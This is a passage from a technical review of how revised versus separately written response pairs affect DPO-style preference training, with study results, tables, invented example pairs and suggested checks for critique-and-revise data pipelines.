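A comparison without rejected responses supports the same conclusion. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* also trained Qwen3-32B on whole reasoning traces supplied by a GPT model. The model then followed the trained instructions in 92% of cases, compared with 87% after training on small edits to its own traces. But the whole traces also taught it something harmful, as its accuracy on olympiad mathematics fell from 61% to 43%, while the small edits lowered it only to 57%.

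### GPT-4 Turbo's revisions of Llama's answers

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues ran the most complete comparison of revised and separate answers, making the revised pairs with a method they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer minimally and copy every part that needed no correction. They then removed revisions that were badly formatted or changed the length too much, which left about 29,000 pairs.

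They built three other datasets from the same prompts:

| Dataset | Chosen response | Rejected response | Edit distance in characters | Shared tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4 Turbo's revision | Llama's answer | 1,108 | 43% |
| On-policy judged | The better of two Llama answers | The other answer | 1,258 | 39% |
| Off-policy judged | The better of two answers by other models | The other answer | 1,203 | 18% |
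| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | Llama's answer | 1,607 | 24% |

They trained Llama on each dataset with five objectives: DPO, the two APO losses, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and KTO-pair, which pushes the chosen response's reward above a moving anchor and the rejected one's below it. The best of the 20 runs used CLAIR pairs and APO-zero. It gained 7.65 points on the June 2024 version of MixEval-Hard, closing 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo.

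The next table gives the average change over all 18 checkpoints, in points, first for the June version and then for the August version.

| Dataset | DPO | KTO-pair | Supervised | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | −1.68 / +2.77 | +0.79 / +2.92 | −0.91 / +0.92 | +2.93 / +4.39 | −5.22 / −3.61 |
| On-policy judged | +0.56 / +2.71 | −0.51 / +1.13 | −0.91 / +2.55 | +0.02 / +2.19 | +1.60 / +3.06 |
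| Off-policy judged | −0.74 / +2.85 | −2.89 / +1.18 | −1.63 / +0.42 | −1.99 / +1.26 | +0.64 / +3.52 |
| Stronger Preferred | −6.94 / −4.40 | −5.21 / +0.50 | +0.49 / +2.73 | −2.72 / −12.02 | −12.51 / +0.16 |

With plain DPO, the revised CLAIR pairs had no advantage over judged pairs of separate Llama answers. On the June version, the best DPO checkpoint gained 0.55 points with CLAIR pairs and 4.00 with the judged pairs. On the August version, the gains were 5.05 and 5.20. CLAIR's advantage therefore depends on using a loss that favors raising the chosen response's probability, and a developer who switches to revised pairs but keeps plain DPO is unlikely to get the 7.65-point gain.

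The Stronger Preferred dataset offers the clearest evidence about stray differences. Supervised training on GPT-4 Turbo's own answers improved the average score on both versions, so they were good examples to imitate. But DPO on the same answers, paired with Llama's, did serious damage. The harm must come largely from the comparison, which counts every difference between GPT-4 Turbo's writing and Llama's as an improvement. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the chosen text in CLAIR pairs, but those pairs keep more of Llama's answer and did much less damage under DPO.

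Displacement does not explain this contrast. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 100 held-out pairs from each dataset. In both CLAIR and Stronger Preferred, Llama's own answers started out likely and the chosen responses unlikely. The curves during training also looked very similar, including DPO's shift from high to low rewards. The benchmark scores still differed greatly, so the movement of the chosen log-probability did not reliably indicate the quality of the trained model. Even after training, the rejected CLAIR answers remained more likely than their revisions in absolute terms, because the revisions had started out much less likely.

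Other results make CLAIR's advantage less certain. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA, one of the 16 sets of questions in the benchmark, and the score on MMLU, another large set, fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. On AlpacaEval, training on on-policy judged pairs with APO-down produced the largest gain, 7.63 points, compared with 5.08 for CLAIR with APO-zero.

The edit distances also show that the revisions were much larger than the minimal edit in the treaty example. In D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' printed example, GPT-4 Turbo corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but it also rewrites most of the surrounding sentences and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The CLAIR experiments therefore compare extensively rewritten answers with separately written ones and do not test one-word edits.

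### Human corrections of translations

*Post-edits Are Preferences Too* used lighter revisions by professional translators. The German data came from Wikipedia and the Russian data from Microsoft Office. The translation edit rate, roughly the number of word edits per 100 words, was 36.4 for German and 17.4 for Russian on the test sets. The study trained Tower-Base, a multilingual model, and scored its translations with XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality (higher is better).

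| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75 | 65.07 |
| Supervised, on the corrections | 97.01 | 93.55 |
| IPO alone | 97.18 | 72.90 |
| Supervised loss and IPO together | 97.51 | 93.73 |
| Supervised, then IPO | 97.48 | 94.40 |
| Supervised, then both losses together | 97.57 | 94.76 |

On the Russian data, where the edits are lighter, IPO scores 20 points below supervised training. The base model's weakness explains this gap better than the lighter edits do. Before training, the model often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the source text. A supervised loss teaches such a model the task directly, whereas a preference loss that compares two good translations does little to teach it.

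The translators had also left 56.7% of the Russian training segments unedited, compared with 6.4% of the German ones. An unedited segment produces a pair of identical texts, from which IPO learns nothing. IPO therefore had about 4,000 useful Russian pairs and 6,600 German ones, while supervised training could use every pair.

The unedited pairs also exaggerate the difference in edit size. The Russian training set averaged 13.6 edits per 100 words, counting the segments with no edits. If edited and unedited segments were equally long, the edited ones averaged about 31. The same calculation gives about 39 for German, if its test set had the same share of unedited segments as its training set. Unedited software text may well be shorter, which would lower the Russian figure, but the gap between the two languages is probably much smaller than the gap between 17.4 and 36.4.

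The step from supervised training to IPO is a fairer test of the Russian corrections, because by then the model could translate. IPO raised the Russian score by 0.85 points and the German score by 0.47. This shows that preference training on lighter edits can help, but the larger Russian gain doesn't show that they are better, because the Russian model had more room to improve.

The preference loss may have helped because supervised training on the corrections also made the uncorrected translations more likely, although the model never trained on them. This happened in German, and in Russian the uncorrected translations gained even more than the corrections. The average gap between their log-probabilities per token in Russian narrowed from 0.161 to 0.133 on the test set, and adding IPO afterwards widened it to 0.263. The probabilities of similar texts evidently rise together as well as fall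 together, so imitating a lightly corrected text may not teach a model to avoid the original error.

After both stages, the German corrections were more likely than under the base model, while the uncorrected translations stayed near or below their original level. Because this comparison is with the base model, the corrections may have gained probability in the first stage and lost some in the second. The study also has no pairs of separately written translations, so it cannot show whether light corrections are better or worse training data than such pairs.

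### The quality of the chosen response

Revising a response usually improves it as well as changing its distance from the other response in the pair. Pan and colleagues tried to separate the quality of the chosen response from the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback prompts, each with several responses ranked by a reward model, and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval.

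When the rejected response was always the worst one, raising the chosen response from the second-lowest rank to the highest increased the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered the win rate only from 36.5% to 33.6%.

In a second set of runs, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening that gap without changing the chosen responses added only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This favors revision, because a chosen response can be useful without being much better than the rejected one. But a light revision of a mediocre answer is usually still mediocre, whereas a separate answer from a better model isn't limited by the quality of the draft.

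The Stronger Preferred results seem to conflict with the claim that the quality of the chosen response matters most, since DPO did badly with GPT-4 Turbo's answers as the chosen responses. The difference may come from how the pairs were built. Pan and colleagues ranked individual responses from several models, whereas in Stronger Preferred one model's responses were always chosen and another's always rejected. A consistent difference in style between chosen and rejected responses is easier for DPO to exploit. If so, high-quality chosen responses help most when their style does not distinguish them from the rejected ones.

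### Edit size with quality held fixed

No published study appears to have compared pairs of equal quality that differ only in the size of the edit, which a direct answer would require. The closest is an experiment in *DCRM*, in which Huang and Goyal chose pairs from five Llama-2-7B responses to each prompt, leaving out one part of their selection measure at a time.

| How they selected the pairs | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
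|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.57% | 8.90% |
| Largest reward margin | 22.36% | 16.67% |
| Full DCRM | 22.41% | 16.07% |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.04% | 14.61% |
| DCRM without the reward margin | 14.81% | 12.97% |

Choosing the closest pairs without regard to reward worked worst, because the closest responses often don't differ in any important way. Taking edit distance into account raised one benchmark score and lowered the other. Closeness is therefore not valuable in itself, at least for this model. The experiment is weaker evidence about deliberate corrections, where an editor makes a small change because it improves the answer. Its pairs were also hundreds of tokens apart on average.

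### Where the two positions conflict

Much of the dispute arises because the two sides consider edits of different sizes. Supporters of minimal pairs mostly compare pairs that differ a lot with pairs that differ even more, while the warning about displacement concerns pairs that are almost identical.

| Typical difference | Evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Much of the answer | CLAIR, *DCRM* | Stray differences can do great harm, but revised pairs need a suitable loss |
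| Several words per sentence | German and Russian post-edits | Preference training helps a model that can already do the task |
| One or a few tokens | Pal and colleagues' controlled tests, letter counting in *SPaR* | The chosen response can lose probability, yet training can still teach the correction |

The two sides also measure different things, as with *DCRM* and CHES. The German translations improved under IPO alone, even though the corrections became less likely.

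The argument for minimal pairs and the displacement argument conflict over the text that the two responses share. The argument for minimal pairs depends on this text being neutral, since it gives DPO nothing to prefer. According to the displacement argument, opposing pushes on the shared text after the edit can leave it less likely than before.

They also draw opposite conclusions from the fact that a near-copy gives DPO only one way to widen the margin. Suppose two separate answers have 200 tokens each. If every chosen token gains 0.04 in log-probability and every rejected token loses 0.04, the margin reaches 16 and the training signal fades, even though the model hasn't learned any particular correction. A one-word correction prevents this shortcut, so the model has to learn the word. But the margin then grows slowly, so the training signal on the shared text stays strong for longer.

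The choice between light revisions and separate answers matters most when few alternatives are correct, as with a wrong digit in a calculation. Rewriting the whole solution would add differences unrelated to the error, but changing only the digit would create the kind of pair most prone to displacement. Small changes did better in the letter-counting test, though the task is artificial and the results don't include the log-probabilities that would show whether displacement occurred.

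## What should be checked when critiques are turned into revised pairs?

In a critique-and-revise pipeline, a model answers a prompt, a person or another model criticizes the answer, and a reviser rewrites it. The rewrite becomes the chosen response, and the original draft usually becomes the rejected one. The most important checks are whether the rewrite is better than the draft and whether training makes the corrected part more likely. Published pipelines do the first check in various ways but rarely report the second.

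### How the critique shapes the pair

Different critiques of the same draft can give DPO very different pairs. Suppose a model writes a 120-token answer about boiling water. If the critique is that 90°C is the wrong boiling point at sea level, the reviser changes one token. If the critique is that the answer doesn't explain the effect of altitude, the reviser adds text, which makes the chosen response longer. If the critique is that the answer repeats itself, the reviser cuts text, which makes the chosen response shorter.

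A critic that keeps making the same kind of complaint introduces the same unintended difference between chosen and rejected responses throughout the dataset. If most complaints are about missing content, the chosen responses are nearly always longer, and DPO can widen the margin by making the model wordier, just as the model in *SPaR*'s letter-writing test learned to use upper case.

A vague critique leaves the reviser more to work out. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) describes a method, CU-DPO, in which the model revises its own low-scoring solutions to mathematics problems. The model is told only that the solution has errors or is incomplete, and that it should fix it without changing the approach. The prompt includes no score, correct answer or criticism of particular steps. Because the model has to find the mistake itself, it may well rewrite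 steps that were already right.

### What existing pipelines reject, verify and filter

In CU-DPO, a model wrote eight solutions to each of 450 problems, and a judge model scored them from 0 to 1. The 1,247 solutions that scored below 0.4 went through up to five rounds of revision, and 87.8% of them reached at least 0.6. Mohsin and colleagues kept a revision only if it scored higher than the original.

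Of the 2,680 pairs meant to teach the model to carry out its solutions better, only 691 (25.8%) include a revised solution, and the rest consist of two original solutions. Training on these pairs raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on one benchmark from 66.1% to 69.8%, but the revisions may have contributed little to this gain.

*SPaR* depends much more on revision. Its refiner searches through a tree of successive rewrites until a judge accepts one. The method is designed to keep the two responses alike, so a filter against near-copies would work against it.

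For Llama 3, human annotators could improve the response they preferred, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback. This produced three ranked responses: the edited one, the original winner and the loser. A developer with such data can pair the edited response with the original winner, which it lightly revises, or with the loser, which is a separate answer. Meta left out pairs that annotators had rated as similar in quality, but this filter would not remove a one-word correction of a serious error.

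In other pipelines, the critic only selects which responses to pair. In *ChatGLM-Math*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a critic that compares a solution with a reference answer, writes an analysis and gives a score from 1 to 10. For each question, they sampled several solutions and paired the correct and incorrect solutions whose scores differed most. In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to rewrite self-critical explanations of bad events in a healthier way. They sampled several rewrites, scored each on four qualities and paired the best with the worst. They also dropped pairs with a ROUGE-L overlap above 0.95 as near-duplicates. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, relative to their lengths.

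*Correct Reasoning Paths Visit Shared Decision Pivots* (Cho, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Cho proposed Bounded-DPO) introduces a method called ROMA. It samples several lines of reasoning that reach the right answer, and a second model condenses them into one short version. The short version becomes the chosen response, and the full-length versions become the rejected ones even though they are also correct.

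| Pipeline | Rejected response | Check on the chosen response | Treatment of similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CU-DPO (Mohsin and colleagues) | A lower-scoring solution | A revision must raise the judge's score | Deliberately includes pairs with close scores |
| *SPaR* | The failed answer | A judge must accept the refinement | Similar wording is the aim |
| Llama 3 | The draft or a separate answer | Human annotators rank the responses | Drops pairs of similar quality |
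| *ChatGLM-Math* (Xu and colleagues) | An incorrect sampled solution | The critic compares it with a reference answer | Removes duplicates, pairs the most different scores |
| Reframing (Zhou and colleagues) | The worst sampled rewrite | Must score at least 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale | Drops pairs with ROUGE-L above 0.95 |
| ROMA (Cho and colleagues) | Longer correct reasoning | Must still lead to the right answer | Pairs differ in length by design |

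The main results of these six pipelines are accuracies, ratings and output lengths, not changes in the chosen responses' log-probability. The nearest substitute comes from Mohsin and colleagues, who plot each solution's implicit reward (β times the change in its log-probability) against the judge's score. The two agree closely (R² = 0.97), but only up to a constant that can differ for each problem.

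That constant could hide displacement. Suppose the judge gives the chosen solution 0.9 and the rejected one 0.3, and β is 0.1. Implicit rewards of 0.9 and 0.3 fit these scores perfectly, and they mean that the chosen solution's log-probability has risen by 9. Implicit rewards of −0.1 and −0.7 fit just as well, but they mean that it has fallen by 1.

### Three invented pairs

The following pairs are invented. All three start from the 120-token draft about boiling water:

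- **One-token correction.** The reviser changes "90" to "100" at the 20th token.
- **Revised paragraph.** The reviser replaces 40 tokens with 70 new ones about altitude.
- **Shortened rewrite.** The reviser deletes 70 tokens and changes nothing else.

The CHES scores are calculated assuming that the average hidden embeddings have length 1 and that the cosine between them is 0.999 for the correction and 0.97 for the other two pairs. Edit distance is also shown divided by the length of the longer response.

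| Invented pair | Tokens, chosen / rejected | Edit distance | ROUGE-L | Raw CHES | Normalized CHES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token correction | 120 / 120 | 1 (0.008) | 0.99 | −14 | −0.001 |
| Revised paragraph | 150 / 120 | 70 (0.47) | 0.59 | −5,040 | −0.03 |
| Shortened rewrite | 50 / 120 | 70 (0.58) | 0.59 | +3,320 | −0.03 |

Edit distance, ROUGE-L and normalized CHES all flag the one-token correction as a risk, while its length does not. The 100 shared tokens after the edit are a concern because, under the earlier assumptions, a few dozen could outweigh the gain at the corrected token. But the pair fixes a factual error and changes nothing else, so it may be one of the most useful in the dataset, and the warning justifies monitoring it rather than deleting it.

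The revised paragraph raises no concern on any of the similarity measures. Its main risk is length, because the chosen response is 25% longer. The new text probably has a low probability under the model, which should make the chosen response's gradient larger and its likelihood less prone to fall at first. However, the revisions D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used also started out unlikely, and DPO still moved their rewards from high to low during training.

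The shortened rewrite has the same edit distance and normalized CHES as the revised paragraph, but its raw CHES is the highest of the three because the rejected response is longer. Revisions that shorten a response therefore need a separate check. DPO could reach a margin of 16 on this pair just by lowering the log-probability of each deleted token by about 0.23. That is desirable if the deleted text was repetition, but not if it was a correct explanation the reader needed.

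In ROMA, training a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on shortened rewrites raised its accuracy from 42.0% to 50.4% on logic questions, from 15.9% to 28.6% on medical questions and from 63.6% to 69.2% on mathematics. Its reasoning averaged 750 tokens, compared with 1,184 after training on its own unedited reasoning. A high raw CHES score would therefore have been a poor reason to discard these pairs, although the chosen responses may still have lost probability.

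### Check that the revision is better

The first check is whether each revision is better than its draft, because a wrong label makes every later measurement misleading. If the revision is worse, a rise in its probability is a failure that would be recorded as a success.

A higher score from a noisy judge is weak evidence that a revision is better than the draft. When Mohsin and colleagues had their judge score 200 solutions five times each, the scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.087. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.12. A revision that improved nothing would then score higher than the draft about half the time.

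Revising only low-scoring drafts adds a bias, because the judge will have underrated some of them by chance, and these would probably score higher the second time even without a revision. The remedy is to score the draft again alongside the revision and require a difference larger than the noise, which here would be about 0.25.

Most of the successful revisions in CU-DPO are probably real improvements by the judge's standard, since their scores rose from below 0.4 to at least 0.6. A single useless revision would gain that much by chance only about 5% of the time. The labels of many other pairs are less certain, because in 42.9% of the pairs in the same training stage, the two scores differ by less than 0.15.

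Ideally, the reviewer should check the revision against something other than the judge's opinion. ROMA requires the condensed reasoning to lead to the known answer, but a correct answer doesn't prove every step is right. The critic in *ChatGLM-Math* separates wholly correct solutions from those that reach the right result by a partly flawed method. When the revision is a small correction, the reviewer should also check that the unchanged text after it still fits.

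### Record length and similarity

For each pair, a developer should record the token count of each response, the edit distance, the position of the first change, the number of shared tokens after the last change and the type of critique. This takes no training and almost no computation. The developer can then see whether one type of critique always lengthens or shortens the answer, and later whether one group of pairs accounts for a fall in the probability of preferred responses.

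These records are more useful for grouping pairs than for deleting them automatically. If a revision only substitutes tokens, a ROUGE-L limit of 0.95 removes the pair when fewer than one token in 20 has changed. The eight-word treaty pair has an overlap of 0.875 and would stay. The same correction in a 200-token answer has an overlap of 0.995 and would be removed, although it matters just as much.

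Zhou and colleagues use their limit to avoid weak or noisy pairs and do not present it as a remedy for displacement. It probably removes few of their pairs, because they compare separately sampled rewrites, which are rarely near-copies. In a pipeline built on minimal corrections, the same limit could remove most of the data.

### Track the chosen response's log-probability by part

The loss and the margin can improve even as the chosen response becomes less likely, so the developer has to measure that response's log-probability directly, on held-out pairs. These should be split from the training data by prompt, because pipelines such as ROMA use the same chosen response in several pairs, and splitting by pair could put that response in both sets.

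For each held-out pair, the developer aligns the two texts and marks the shared prefix, the edited span and the shared suffix. One forward pass through the reference model and one through each saved checkpoint give the log-probability of every token. Subtracting the reference values and adding up the differences within each part shows where the response gained or lost. Two invented readings for the one-token correction illustrate why the total is not enough:

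| Invented reading | Prefix | Edited token | Suffix | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction learned | −0.2 | +1.5 | −3.3 | −2.0 |
| Correction lost | +1.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +2.0 |

The first reading counts as displacement, even though the model has become more likely to give the right temperature. In the second, the chosen response has become more likely overall, but the model has become less likely to give the right temperature.

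When a revision only deletes text, the most informative tokens to check are the first one after each cut and the end-of-response token. They show whether the model has learned to skip the deleted text and stop earlier.

Lai and colleagues' experiments support measuring the shared and revised tokens separately, because DPO and their token-weighted loss differed mainly in how much they shifted the probability of the shared tokens. Deciding how large a fall in the chosen response's probability is acceptable still takes judgment. It is also sensible to measure at several checkpoints, in case that probability rises early and falls later.

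### Sample the model to see what gained

Log-probabilities can show that a response became less likely, but not what became more likely in its place. For a short correction, the developer can give the model the prompt and the response up to the edit, then list the most likely next tokens before and after training. A shift in probability from "100" to "212", the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit, may be benign, but a shift to "95" is harmful.

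The developer should also compare complete answers to held-out prompts from before and after training, because the model may never produce the text that precedes the edit. The comparison should cover accuracy, length, repetition and stopping. With 200 prompts and an accuracy near 50%, two independent sets of answers can differ by up to about 10 percentage points by chance, so a small test will only reveal large changes.

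The evaluation should not rely only on the judge that built the pairs, since the model may have learned that judge's preferences in training. Zhou and colleagues used two measurements that did not involve the scoring rubric from the training data. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of outputs, an expert preferred the DPO model's version 84 times. The density of absolutist words, a marker of unhealthy thinking, also fell by 50.6%.

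### Choose a remedy

What to do depends on which part of the text lost probability and what gained it. The last column of the table separates experimental results from inferences.

| What the checks show | What to try | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen response falls, but the sampled answers improve | Keep plain DPO | Experiments: translations improved while the corrections lost probability |
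| One group of pairs accounts for the harm | Filter out that group, and compare with removing as many pairs at random | Experiments on refusals, but filtering by CHES did not help on UltraFeedback. The random comparison is an inference |
| The model can hardly do the task yet | Supervised training first | Experiments on Russian translation |
| Worse answers replace a good chosen response | DPO-Positive or an added supervised term | Experiments: both protect the chosen probability, with mixed effects on quality |
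| The edit gains but the shared text falls | Lower weights on shared tokens, with a separate constraint to keep them stable | Experiments on short dialogue replies. For one-token corrections, an inference |

Supervised training before DPO is common, but the evidence for it is mixed when the model can already do the task. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on its own correct solutions and then sampled new pairs from the fine-tuned model for DPO. DPO alone was unstable, so they added a supervised loss on the chosen solutions. The full procedure raised the average score on two mathematics benchmarks from 52.4 to 61.6. The instability may have involved displacement, but it could have had other causes.

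In ROMA, supervised training before DPO made little difference or slightly lowered scores. When the second model was fine-tuned to condense reasoning in the relevant subject, DPO alone scored higher than supervised training followed by DPO on all three benchmarks, for instance 28.6% compared with 26.4% on medical questions. When the original model did the condensing, supervised training followed by DPO scored higher, by 0.6 points or less.

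Supervised training did worse than DPO in the reframing experiment. With the same data and settings, supervised training on the chosen rewrites raised the rating for constructive coping by 0.15 points on the five-point scale, while DPO raised it by 0.70. Supervised training also lowered coherence by 0.19, and DPO raised it by 0.08. Using identical settings may have favored DPO, because the two methods often need different learning rates.
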